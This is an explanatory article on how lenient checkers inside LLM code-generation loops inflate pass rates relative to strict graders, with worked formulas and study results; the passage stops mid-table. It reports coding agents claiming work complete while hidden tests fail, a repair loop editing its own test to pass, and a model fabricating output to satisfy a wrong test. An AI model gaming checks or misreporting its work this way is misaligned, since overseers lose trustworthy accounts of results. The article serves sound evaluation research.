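# When the checker used during LLM code generation is looser than the final grader

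## What the two checkers do, and when a difference between them inflates a score

Systems that write software with a large language model (LLM) usually run the model's first attempt through an automatic check, such as a compiler or a set of tests, and use the result to decide what to do next. When someone later evaluates the system, a check runs again to produce a score. The two checks often differ, and the one inside the system is often more lenient. Whether that leniency inflates a published score depends mostly on which check produced the score.

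### The loop and its checker

The model receives a task, such as resolving a bug report or translating a C program into Rust, and writes code. A checker then examines the code. If it finds a fault, the system typically adds the error message to the model's next prompt and asks for a correction. This cycle is called a repair loop. *ProdPilot* (2026), a paper on preparing AI-written projects for deployment, gives the usual stopping rule, which is to end the loop when the check passes or a budget runs out. Other systems discard a failed attempt and start again, or generate many candidates and use the checker to select one. In coding agents, which run commands and edit files on their own, the model often writes the tests too, and it decides when to stop.

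Software testers use the word oracle for whatever decides that a program's output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A test runs the function on 1900 and gets "false". To judge that answer, the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, and testers call this the oracle problem. Here, an oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program is acceptable, such as a compiler, a test suite, a proof checker, or another LLM that reads the code.

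The in-loop checker is the oracle the system consults during generation to decide whether to continue, repair, retry, select or stop. The final grader is the oracle whose verdict is meant to count, though it can still be wrong. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has one true oracle, since engineers may have different expectations.

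A pass rate is the share of tasks whose output a particular checker accepts, so it can't be interpreted without knowing which checker was used. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for code with machine-checked proofs, fails a program that runs correctly if the model did not also supply the proof, even though an ordinary test suite would pass it.

A false acceptance occurs when the in-loop checker accepts a program that the stricter grader rejects. A false rejection occurs when the in-loop checker rejects a program that the grader would have passed. The more familiar term "false positive" is best avoided because researchers use it for both kinds of error. *More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses it for a bad program that was accepted, while *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) defines it as a passed test reported as failed.

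### One hundred programs

Suppose a system produces 100 programs and the checker in its loop accepts 80. A strict grader passes 60 of those 80 and none of the 20 that the checker rejected.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop accepts | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Loop rejects | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

There are 20 false acceptances and no false rejections. What the public learns from these programs depends on how the evaluator arranges the scoring.

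### The strict grader scores everything

The published figure of 60 is not inflated, since the 20 false acceptances already count as failures. The loose checker can only have lowered the score, because the loop stopped work on those 20 programs when it might still have repaired them.

*Verifiers in the Loop* (Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for code translation. It checks each statement of the new program as the model writes it. For C to Rust, the in-loop checker is the Rust compiler with some errors suppressed, including errors about names not yet defined. For JavaScript to TypeScript, the loop also ignores several classes of type error. At the end, the compiler with nothing suppressed grades every method, including the baselines. On 300 C programs the system reached 82.0%, against 72.3% for a baseline that checks only complete programs. A name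 still undefined at the end would have counted against either method, so suppressing these errors during generation cannot have produced the lead.

The harm from the early stops is harder to estimate. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and scored the patches with hidden tests, which the agent never sees. In about 30% of the runs where the agent had seen its own test pass, the patch failed the hidden tests.

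Many of these agents kept working after their first passing test. Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands, which accounted for 42% of the cost of its runs in the agent framework mini-SWE-agent and 66% in another framework, SWE-agent. In 80–87% of the mini-SWE-agent cases, it then submitted the patch it already had, so more effort with the same weak evidence seldom changed the result. These figures don't show what the agent would have repaired if a stricter check had exposed the fault.

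On long tasks, too, the agent's judgement can differ from the grader's. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents chains of multi-hour programming requests and graded each step with a separate verifier. The agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and named no failing check. This does not affect the benchmark's scores, which come from the verifier.

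### The loop's own verdict becomes the score

Now suppose the evaluator publishes the number of times the loop accepted, which is 80. That number includes all 20 false acceptances as successes. This is easy to do because the loop's verdicts are already in the logs, while running a second grader takes extra work.

Shen and colleagues measured such a difference. Their system translates parallel scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of programming parallel hardware. Its loop accepts a translation if the program exits without an error code and prints no failure marker, and the paper's headline correctness rates come from this same check. They then had an LLM re-examine 999 saved outputs, from their own system and an older one, under stricter criteria. The pass rate fell from 70.1% to 58.4%. The LLM rejected 117 of the programs that the loops had accepted, about one in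 six, and accepted none that the loops had rejected.

The 100 programs fit that pattern, though the LLM's instructions partly explain the absence of false rejections. The LLM had to treat a printed failure or an empty output as decisive, so many programs that had failed in the loop were unlikely to get a better verdict from it. The 58.4% also depends on the LLM's judgment as another oracle, which may itself be wrong.

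With agents, the in-loop verdict may be only the decision to submit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,750 agent runs in which one model submitted work in every trial and resolved 44% under an external oracle. Passing self-written tests is better evidence than submission, but still unreliable. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that change in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended on a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests.

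### Loop and grader share the same loose standard

Here the evaluator does run a separate final check, but it is as lenient as the one in the loop. The published figure is again 80, and the loop and the grader agree on every program. The risk is that readers will take "passed" to mean something stricter.

In the Rust study by Zhou and colleagues, the check in the loop and the final gate both test only whether the code compiles, although the final gate has all the compiler's errors switched on. Of the 300 translations, 82.0% compiled, but only 8.3% also gave the same output as the original C program on every test input. Zhou and colleagues publish both numbers and call the first a compilation pass rate, so anyone who reads the definition won't be misled. Someone who saw only the 82% and took it as the share of working translations would overestimate that share about tenfold.

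Grading competing methods by the same loose standard treats them alike, but their ranking may still change under a stricter one. In the TypeScript experiment, the final gate left the compiler's "strict" setting off. A recheck with the setting on cut the new system's score from 46.0% to 26.7% and the baseline's from 33.3% to 20.7%, so the new system's lead shrank by about half. In the Rust experiment, the lead disappeared when the programs' output was compared with the C program's. The baseline matched in 9.3% of cases, slightly more than the new system, and the difference is well within chance.

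### Two methods face different checkers

Suppose two teams produce the same 100 programs shown in the table. One reports how many pass the checker in its generation loop, and the other reports how many pass the strict grader. The first team appears to lead by 80 to 60.

The figures from Shen and colleagues show how much this could change a real comparison. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, their system scored 88.7% on the in-loop check and 71.4% on the stricter one. The older system, LASSI, scored 65.5% and 46.4%. Their system therefore leads by 23 points on the in-loop check and 25 on the stricter one. Comparing its in-loop score with LASSI's stricter score would raise the lead to 42 points, and the reverse would cut it to 6. Shen and colleagues applied both checks to both systems, so their comparison does not have this fault.

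Two test harnesses (the programs that run the tests and record the results) can give different results even when both are meant to apply the same standard. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) scored the same saved outputs with two harnesses and got pass rates 0.6 to 2.6 points apart. The harness with extra guards against false passes gave the higher numbers, which is the opposite of what a reader would expect from its description. A point or two matters when competitors are close, and *Decided or Open?* (2026) cites a finding that statistical tests could not separate any neighbouring pair among the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports a perfect score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, but calls it not comparable with published figures because their test harnesses and sampling settings vary.

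### When the loop is stricter than the grader

Sometimes the in-loop checker is stricter than the grader. Suppose the loop accepts 50 programs and the grader would pass those and 10 more. Publishing the loop's verdict would then understate the result by 10 programs. If the grader does the scoring, the result depends on what the system does with the 10 programs that only the grader would pass. It may run out of budget and submit them anyway, which only wastes effort. But it may also discard them or keep "repairing" them until they break, which can lower the score.

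*Nexus* (2025), a paper on generating better test oracles, warns that a wrong oracle can lead a model to alter correct code or add new bugs. In its experiment, GPT-4.1-Mini had one round to fix faulty HumanEval programs. With feedback from the paper's improved tests, 69.32% of the repaired programs passed the hidden tests, compared with 28.41% when the feedback came from tests that a model simply wrote on request.

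*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) examined such damage in a repair loop that relied on generated tests. Of 291 repairs that the loop kept, 11 raised the program's score on the generated tests but made the program do worse on an outside benchmark. One generated test wrongly required a directory listing to include the directory's own name, and the model made up an entry to satisfy it. A bad test can thus reject correct code and accept the wrong code that replaces it. Overly strict tests were only part of the problem. Of the ten cases from open-weight models, three involved wrong expectations about function, five security tests that rewarded unsafe behaviour, and two tests that covered too little.

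### Why a loose in-loop checker may be the right choice

The most obvious reason to use a looser checker during generation is that the code is unfinished. A compiler run on the first half of a program will report missing definitions and unclosed brackets, and a loop that acted on those reports would use its budget fixing errors that the second half would remove.

Speed and cost also matter because a loop calls its checker so often. In the TypeScript experiment by Zhou and colleagues, one pass of the compiler and style checker took about 1.8 seconds, and the loop made about 260 passes per program, so checking each program took nearly eight minutes. For Rust, they ran the slower comparison with the original program's output only at the end.

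The last reason is to keep the graded cases secret, so that an agent cannot tune its solution to them. Zeng and colleagues often give agents public checks to work with, but they grade most tasks on different, hidden cases. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) goes further and builds its in-loop checker from the text of the bug report alone. It calls a patch that passes this checker "promising", never "resolved", and accepts that an over-strict check will sometimes underrate a correct patch.

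### A mismatch is different from a flaw in the grader

An oracle mismatch is a disagreement between two checkers. A single checker can also be wrong by itself, and if it is used both in the loop and as the final grader, there is no mismatch. We can tell the two problems apart by imagining the final grader inside the loop. This would remove the mismatch but leave any flaw in the grader. It would also let the system tune its code to the grader.

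*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes two programs that both pass a benchmark's full set of tests, yet on one valid input of seven numbers the first prints 159 and the second 167. If the problem has a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong. A loop or a grader that used those tests would accept both programs, and revealing the error would take a new test, because rerunning the grader on the saved programs would only pass them again.

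New tests can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews the SWE-ABS project, which strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. Before that evaluation, the project's researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the added tests relied on particular behaviour of the reference patch, so a different but valid fix could fail. They revised or removed those tests, but the count of 2,184 is accurate only if the revised suite is correct.

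A flawed grader can also be far too harsh. MBPP, another set of short programming problems, leaves the name of the required function out of its prompts, but its tests call the function by that name. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, a Qwen base model given 128 attempts at each problem solved 12.45% of the problems at least once. When the researchers added the function name to the prompt and generated new answers, it solved 79.38%.

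## How much a loose checker can add to a pass rate

The example of 100 programs assumed 20 false acceptances. In a real system, the number of false acceptances depends on how often the model is right, how often the checker lets a wrong program through, and how many attempts the loop allows. The number of attempts can matter most. A checker that accepts one wrong program in ten may add between a few points and nearly fifty points to a pass rate.

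The reported pass rate is the share of tasks on which the in-loop checker accepted a program. The true pass rate is the share of tasks on which the strict grader would pass the accepted program. Inflation is the reported rate minus the true rate.

### One attempt

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a task is correct, and let f be the probability that the checker accepts an attempt that is wrong. Assume for now that the checker never rejects a correct program. It then accepts an attempt with probability

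a = p + (1 − p)f

The term (1 − p)f is the inflation. If f is 10%, the loop reports a 64% pass rate for a model that is right 60% of the time and 28% for one that is right 20% of the time. The loose checker therefore inflates the weaker model's pass rate more and shrinks the gap between the two from 40 points to 36. With a single attempt, the inflation cannot exceed f.

### Several attempts at one task

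Suppose the loop now discards a rejected program and starts again, up to N times, stopping at the first acceptance. We assume the attempts are independent, so p and f stay the same however many have failed.

The loop reaches attempt number k only if the checker rejected all k − 1 earlier ones, which has probability (1 − a)^(k − 1). At that attempt it stops with a correct program with probability p, stops with a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f, and otherwise goes on. Adding up the N attempts gives:

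- reported rate: 1 − (1 − a)^N
- true rate: (p/a) × [1 − (1 − a)^N]

The true rate divided by the reported rate is p/a for any N. More attempts produce more acceptances, but the accepted programs for that task are no more likely to be correct. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for a loop that samples until the checker accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that it also holds for a system that generates all N programs first and then submits a random accepted one.

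With p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the share of accepted programs that are correct is 0.5/0.55, or 91%. This share is much lower when correct programs are rare. If the model solves a task once in 100 attempts and the checker accepts one in 100 wrong programs, only about half of the accepted programs are correct.

Dorner and colleagues also give the average number of attempts until one is accepted as 1/a. On a task the model cannot solve, a checker with f = 0.1 ends the search after ten attempts on average, while a strict checker would never end it. An evaluator who looks only at the loop's own logs will find that the loosely checked system succeeds more often and needs fewer attempts.

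### A benchmark with easy and impossible tasks

The correct share stays constant only within one task. Suppose the model has a 0.5 probability per attempt of solving each task in half of a benchmark, can never solve the tasks in the other half, and f is 0.1 throughout.

| Attempts allowed | Reported rate | True rate | Correct share of accepted programs | True rate with a strict checker in the loop |
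|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 25.0% | 76.9% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 44.6% | 64.1% | 48.4% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 45.5% | 48.4% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 50.0% |

On the first attempt, the checker accepts a program for 55% of the solvable tasks and 10% of the impossible ones, an average of 32.5%. After 20 attempts, it has accepted at least one program for practically every solvable task and for 87.8% of the impossible ones (1 − 0.9^20). The inflation has grown from 7.5 points to more than 48, although the model and the checker have not changed.

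In every row, 91% of the programs accepted for solvable tasks are correct. The overall share of correct programs falls because solvable tasks leave the loop early. After a few rounds, most of the remaining tasks are impossible, and any program accepted for an impossible task is wrong.

The last column shows that the loose checker also lowers the highest pass rate the model can reach. With a strict checker, 20 attempts would have solved essentially all the solvable tasks, or 50% of the benchmark. With the loose checker, the pass rate stops at 45.5%, because on one solvable task in eleven the checker accepts a wrong program before the model has written a correct one.

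That loss of 4.5 points assumes each task has its own allowance of attempts. If the tasks share a budget, a strict checker may let the system spend most of it on a task it will never solve. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on dividing a fixed budget among problems, simulated noisy checkers and found that false acceptances could increase the number of problems truly solved at intermediate budgets, because they made one of the methods stop working on hard problems sooner. The paper's own method, which already moves on from hard problems, did worse with false acceptances.

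Real benchmarks can have a similar split. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, the baseline agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It solved 83 tasks in none of the runs, 10 in all of them, and 35 in some. If p were similar for every task, fewer tasks would fall at the extremes. Eight failures do not prove that a task is impossible, though, since an agent with a 10% chance of success per run would fail all eight 43% of the time.

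### The average false acceptance rate is not enough

The example also assumes that f is the same for every task. Suppose instead that the tests accept anything on one task in ten and are perfect on the rest. The average f is still 0.1, and after one attempt the reported rate is still 32.5% and the true rate 25%. After 20 attempts, the reported rate is only 55% and the true rate is 47.5%. The inflation is still 7.5 points, because all the false acceptances come from the tasks whose tests accept anything, and those tasks pass on the first attempt.

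Two checkers can therefore show the same pass-rate inflation with one attempt per task but differ by about 40 percentage points after 20 attempts. To predict the effect of more attempts, an evaluator needs to know how false acceptances are spread across tasks.

The available measurements suggest that the wrong programs a loose checker accepts are concentrated in a few problems. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, using the public tests as the checker and the full set of tests as the grader. The public tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems, but many for a few. The jump to 93.9% is therefore closer to a bad case than a typical one, at least for tests of that kind. A checker that ignores a whole class of errors may behave differently, because the same weakness affects every task.

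### The 2024 experiments

Interest in repeated attempts grew after *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much they could improve weak models' results. The paper measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, with up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

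The 56% counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the benchmark's own tests. The same tests pick the winning patch and grade it, so there is no mismatch, but with 250 patches per issue, a weakness in them is more likely to let a bad patch through. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues had flaky tests, which can give different results on the same patch. Two of the issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, and some patches passed only when the elements happened to be in the expected order. If each bad patch has a 1% chance of passing by luck, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 will pass. The effect here seems to have been small, since the results were similar when the researchers removed the affected issues.

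Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested what happens when the checker is looser than the grader. They used the original HumanEval tests as the checker and HumanEval+, which adds many more test cases to the same problems, as the grader. They did the same with MBPP and its extended version, MBPP+. For most models they had 200 programs per HumanEval problem, and they ran those that passed the original tests on the extended ones. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because their lists contained only whole numbers.

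A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. For several of these models, p/a was lower than the first-attempt solve rate of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, so no number of attempts could have brought them up to that rate. Much of the effect came from problems with poor tests, which fits the concentration that Iyengar found.

The researchers then asked how many attempts a user should allow if wrong code does harm. They gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty for a false acceptance. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even when computation was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero, meaning the user would do better not to run the model.

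A simplified model in the paper's appendix shows why the best number of attempts is so low. For Llama 3.1 8B, it treats 58% of HumanEval problems as easy, with a probability p = 0.87 that an attempt is correct, and the rest as hard, with p = 0.13. It assumes the checker accepts a wrong program with probability f = 0.25. On the first attempt, the checker accepts a correct program 56% of the time and a wrong one 11% of the time. If it rejects two attempts, the problem is almost certainly hard, and the third attempt has a 15% chance of yielding an accepted correct program and a 21% chance of yielding an accepted wrong one. A user who considers a wrong program as bad as a correct one is good should therefore stop after two attempts. With no limit on attempts, the reported pass rate would approach 100% and the true rate about 72%.

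False acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Later tests of the same claim

Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs from that study and measured f itself, the chance that the original tests accept a wrong program. Across 17 models, f rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have more wrong programs among those accepted, because f is a share of wrong programs and that finding is about a share of accepted programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with f at 1.5%, and a strong one is right 85% of the time with f at 31%. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against 5% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

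The false acceptance rate f therefore depends on both the model and the checker. An evaluator who measured a test suite's f on last year's model can't assume that it holds for a better one.

Iyengar also checked whether the formula, extended to let difficulty and checker errors vary by task, could use a small trial to predict results with many attempts. It did modestly better than a curve fitted to the early results. On HumanEval, its forecasts missed the measured success rate by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.1 for the curve. On CodeContests, with up to 8,192 attempts, the formula's error was 2.1 points and the curve's was 2.8. Forecasts that ignored the checker's errors were much worse, missing by 6 to 24 points with real checkers.

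In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) varied the checker while keeping the problems and the model fixed. They tested Qwen3-8B with seven checkers on harder problems from LiveCodeBench, another collection of contest problems. Four checkers were artificial and rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. The other three used the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, or both. Extra attempts helped mainly when the checker was strong enough to reject wrong programs.

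This follows from the formula. A checker that rejects nothing has f = 1, so p/a equals p and filtering leaves the share of correct programs unchanged. On a task with p = 0.2, even the artificial checker that rejects 75% of wrong programs raises that share only to 50%.

The other way to improve p/a is to raise p. Yoshiyama and colleagues had the model make up problems related to each target problem, then trained it on them before it tried the target. Without a checker, this raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points. It barely helped on problems the model had originally solved less than 10% of the time, where a loose checker does the most damage.

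### When the checker also rejects correct programs

This section has so far assumed that the checker never rejects a correct program. Stroebl and colleagues made this true of their data by dropping 14 HumanEval problems on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Other evaluators may not be able to drop such problems. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, at least one of the listed solutions failed. Some problems allow several right answers but have tests that accept only one, and some test inputs break the rules stated in the problem.

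If the checker accepts a correct program with probability t, the share of accepted programs that are correct becomes tp / (tp + (1 − p)f). When f is zero, false rejections only add extra attempts. Otherwise, each false rejection leads to another attempt, which may produce a wrong program that the checker accepts. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, lowering t from 1 to 0.5 cuts the correct share from 91% to 83%.

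With only one attempt, even a few false rejections can lower the pass rate substantially. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a language model judged the patches. Submitting only the patches it approved lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt.

False rejections are not necessarily rarer than false acceptances. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on reviving old software with coding agents, reports 28 defects in its own checkers, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model for all but one of the discrepancies. The count may understate false acceptances, since people are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass.

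### Why repair is different from trying again

The formulas assume that attempts are independent. In a repair loop, however, each attempt builds on the last, and the model receives no message about errors the checker ignores. Those errors tend to stay in the code while the model fixes the others.

A model might write 100 wrong programs, of which ten contain only faults that the checker ignores, 60 contain only faults that it reports, and 30 contain both kinds. At first the checker accepts ten, so f is 0.1. The model then fixes every reported fault and changes nothing else. The checker now accepts all 100 programs, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. The repair was worthwhile, but it also quadrupled the false acceptances, an increase that could not have been predicted from the original f alone.

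A repair may also satisfy the check without solving the general problem. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes an issue in the web framework Django, which displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation. A generated test checked one simple value. The repaired code displayed that value correctly but returned a blank for values that JSON cannot represent, and the hidden test checked for that case.

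The study covered 449 issues. One existing system wrote a patch for each issue, another wrote a test from the issue's description, and the model then had up to 15 rounds to make the two agree. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test before any repair, and 50 of them (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. Another 22 patches passed the generated test after repair, and 14 of those (63.6%) failed the benchmark's tests. With GPT-4o, the benchmark's tests failed 33.0% of the patches that had passed before repair and 13 of the 22 (59.1%) that passed only after it.

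Repair is not the only possible cause of the difference. The loop worked only on issues where the first patch had failed the generated test, and these were probably harder on average. The two-group example shows that late acceptances on hard tasks are more often false even when every attempt is independent. To separate the effect of repair from that of difficulty, an evaluator could give the same issues fresh attempts instead of repairs and regrade both sets of patches. The loop could also change the checker by editing the test, and it did so in 4 of Claude's 22 cases.

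Hiding the test from the model did not solve the problem, because the loop still keeps any patch that passes a weak test. When the researchers told Claude only whether its patch had passed, with no test code or other diagnostic information, the loop gained 14 patches instead of 22, and 8 of the 14 still failed the benchmark's tests. For GPT-4o, 11 of the 16 patches gained failed those tests.

Counting the patches that pass after repair also overstates the gain. In the main experiment with Claude, 8 of these 22 patches were correct, but one had already been correct before repair, and repair broke two other patches that had been correct. The loop would log 22 more successes, although the number of resolved issues rose by five.

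## Compilers and type checkers with errors filtered out or strictness turned off

A developer can list the errors that a loose compiler check ignores. Each message from rustc, the Rust compiler, or tsc, the TypeScript compiler, has a code, and the developer relaxes the check by choosing codes to discard or settings to turn off.

### Why unfinished code needs a lenient check

Compilers check complete programs, but a loop that checks code while the model is still writing it has to determine whether the unfinished program can still become valid.

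Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, put the difference formally. Let L be the set of valid programs in a language. The set of beginnings that can still lead to a valid program is

Lᵖ = {s : for some s′, the text s followed by s′ is in L}

where s′ may be empty. An ordinary compiler tests whether s is in L, but the loop needs to test whether s is in Lᵖ. It should ignore an error if some continuation would remove it, and act on the error if none would.

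In one of their examples, an unfinished TypeScript function contains a number called `num`, and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. The built-in function `parseInt` takes a string. If the model continues with `.toString()`, the argument becomes a string and the program can still be valid. If it continues with `, 10)`, the program has a type error that no later code can remove.

An exact test for Lᵖ is rarely practical in a language as complex as TypeScript or Rust. A common shortcut is to patch the fragment, run the ordinary compiler on it, and discard the messages that usually result from incompleteness. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier system, ROCODE, that did this for Python by inserting placeholder statements and ignoring some end-of-file errors.

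Filtering errors by code is imperfect because an error code does not show whether the error is temporary. A call to an undefined function gets the same error code whether the model defines the function twenty lines later or never does. A filter that ignores this error code will therefore accept some partial programs that it should reject. It will miss more real errors if it also ignores errors that later code seldom fixes.

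### Checking, committing and rolling back

The translation system of Zhou and colleagues takes this shortcut, and their paper documents every relaxation. The system works as follows:

1. The model writes to the end of a statement.
2. A component called the renderer closes any open brackets. Without this step, rustc would stop at the syntax error, since it parses the whole file before it checks types.
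3. The compiler checks the result, and the system discards the messages on its filter list.
4. If no messages remain, the system saves a checkpoint, which the paper calls a commit. Otherwise it rolls back to the last checkpoint, and the model tries again with the error message in its prompt.
5. If the same error keeps returning, the system deletes more code, back to the start of the enclosing block or function. After a fixed number of failures it abandons the attempt.

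Step 5 matters because the faulty line is often not the one the compiler reports. In one case, the model assigned a second value to a Rust variable called `sold`, which Rust allows only if the variable is declared mutable. The model rewrote the assignment three times and got the same error each time. The system then deleted the whole block, the model rewrote the declaration, and the translation passed after 652 tokens. With step 5 disabled, the model used its full budget of 3,600 tokens on the same case without producing a complete program.

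An outer loop around these steps checks each finished attempt and, if the program fails, shows the model the errors and asks for another attempt. The baseline has the same outer loop but doesn't check the program while the model is writing it. Both methods may generate up to 16 tokens for each token of the original program.

The system thus uses oracles at three levels:

| Level | When it runs | C to Rust | JavaScript to TypeScript |
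|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop | During writing | rustc, minus filtered errors | tsc with "strict" off, minus filtered errors; ESLint |
| Outer loop | After each attempt | rustc | tsc with "strict" off; ESLint |
| Final evaluation | On the submitted program | rustc; comparison with the C program's output | tsc with "strict" off; ESLint |

ESLint is a separate tool that enforces coding rules. Here it requires the model to write type annotations explicitly.

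The outer loop and the final compilation test are identical, so the mismatch in the compile scores is only between the inner loop and these two levels.

### What the inner loop ignores

Some filters deal with missing context. For Rust, the inner loop discards errors about types (E0412), functions or values (E0425), and modules (E0433) that the compiler cannot find. It also discards some errors about types that lack a required capability (E0277), because later code might supply it. For TypeScript, it discards errors about missing names (TS2304 and TS2552), missing modules (TS2307), and class properties with no initial value (TS2564). The system also drops any ESLint message about text beyond the point the model has reached, because the renderer wrote that text.

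Most of these errors are expected in an unfinished program, but filtering them out can also hide real mistakes. For example, the compiler reports TS2552 when it cannot find a name but finds a similar one, which often indicates a misspelling. Filtering out TS2564 has no effect in this experiment, because TypeScript reports that error only under one of its strict settings, which are all off.

For TypeScript, the inner loop also discards four codes for type errors:

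- TS2322, for assigning a value of the wrong type
- TS2345, for passing an argument of the wrong type
- TS2339, for using a property that the type does not have
- TS2551, for the same fault when the compiler can suggest a similar property name

According to Zhou and colleagues, filtering out these errors keeps the model from wasting its budget on errors it cannot yet fix. In partial code, they write, these errors often reflect missing information about outside types, or choices that become clear only in the full program.

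A retry can be wasted if the model rewrites only the line where the checker reports the error. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (Yee and Guha, 2023) gives a JavaScript example that creates an empty object with `var point = {}` and then sets `point.x = 42`. TypeScript reports TS2339 on the second line because an empty object has no property `x`. If the program needs that property, the model has to change the first line, for example by declaring which properties the object may have.

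But no code after the second line can remove this error, so by the test of Lᵖ the loop should reject the fragment. The four type-error filters do not distinguish errors that are hard to fix at the current statement from errors that will disappear as more code is generated. Zhou and colleagues intend every committed beginning to be extendable into a program that passes all the checks, but with these filters the system can commit one that cannot be extended this way.

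The remaining relaxation is `strict: false`, which applies at all three levels. TypeScript's `strict` option turns on extra checks. One of them, `strictNullChecks`, makes the compiler treat a missing value (`null` or `undefined`) as a separate type, so it reports code that uses a possibly missing value without first checking for it. Another, `noImplicitAny`, reports places where the compiler cannot work out a type and would silently fall back on `any`, a type that switches off most checking.

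The ESLint rule makes up for part of this by requiring annotations, but a model can satisfy it by writing an explicit `any`, which strict mode also permits. Sometimes `any` is the only annotation the compiler accepts. Yee and Guha give the example of a function `f(x)` that returns `x + x`, in a program that calls it once with a number and once with a string.

### One program under three checks

The following program has one error that the inner loop filters out and another that only strict mode detects.

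```typescript
function area(side: number): number {
  return side * side;
}

function firstLetter(word: string | null): string {
  return word.charAt(0);
}

console.log(area("3"));
console.log(firstLetter(null));
```

The call `area("3")` passes a string where the function expects a number, which TypeScript reports as TS2345. The expression `word.charAt(0)` is unsafe because `word` may be null, which TypeScript reports as TS18047 in strict mode. Changing `"3"` to `3` fixes only the first error.

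| Check | Program as written | After changing `"3"` to `3` |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, "strict" off | Accepts | Accepts |
| Unfiltered, "strict" off | Rejects: TS2345 | Accepts |
| Unfiltered, "strict" on | Rejects: TS2345, TS18047 | Rejects: TS18047 |

If a user ignores the errors and runs the original program anyway, the first call prints 9, because JavaScript converts the string to a number before multiplying. The second call crashes, so the unfiltered check catches a harmless error here but misses a serious one.

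TS2345 can also point to a real bug. Mündler and colleagues show a program that the small model Gemma 2 2B wrote to return the numbers in a list that have no even digits, in increasing order. Given 15, 33, 1422 and 1, it should return 1, 15 and 33. Instead it splits each number into digits, keeps the odd ones, and tries to add them as strings to a list of numbers. The compiler reports TS2345 on that line. A loop that filtered out TS2345 would have accepted the line. But reporting the error doesn't guarantee a correct program either, because a model could convert each digit back to a number, and the program would then compile and return 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5.

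### Do the filters affect the scores?

The filters cannot inflate the published compile rates, because every method's final output goes through the same unfiltered check. The outer loop also limits the harm from filtering, because it reports any remaining TS2345 errors to the model after each attempt and before the next.

Zhou and colleagues never test whether the filters help or hurt the system's real performance. Their ablations, experiments that remove one part of the system at a time, use 100 C programs. The full system compiled 85% of them. The rate fell to 74% when the inner loop withheld error messages from the model, to 79% when it could delete only one statement at a time, and to 70% when it abandoned an attempt at the first error. All the ablations used the same filter list, and none covered TypeScript, where the list is longest.

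The results for individual error codes offer a hint. For each code, the paper reports how many programs the baseline failed with that error on its first attempt, and how many of those the new system solved in one attempt.

| Error in the baseline's first attempt | Does the inner loop report it? | Programs | Solved by the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing type annotation (ESLint) | Yes | 118 | 23 (19.5%) |
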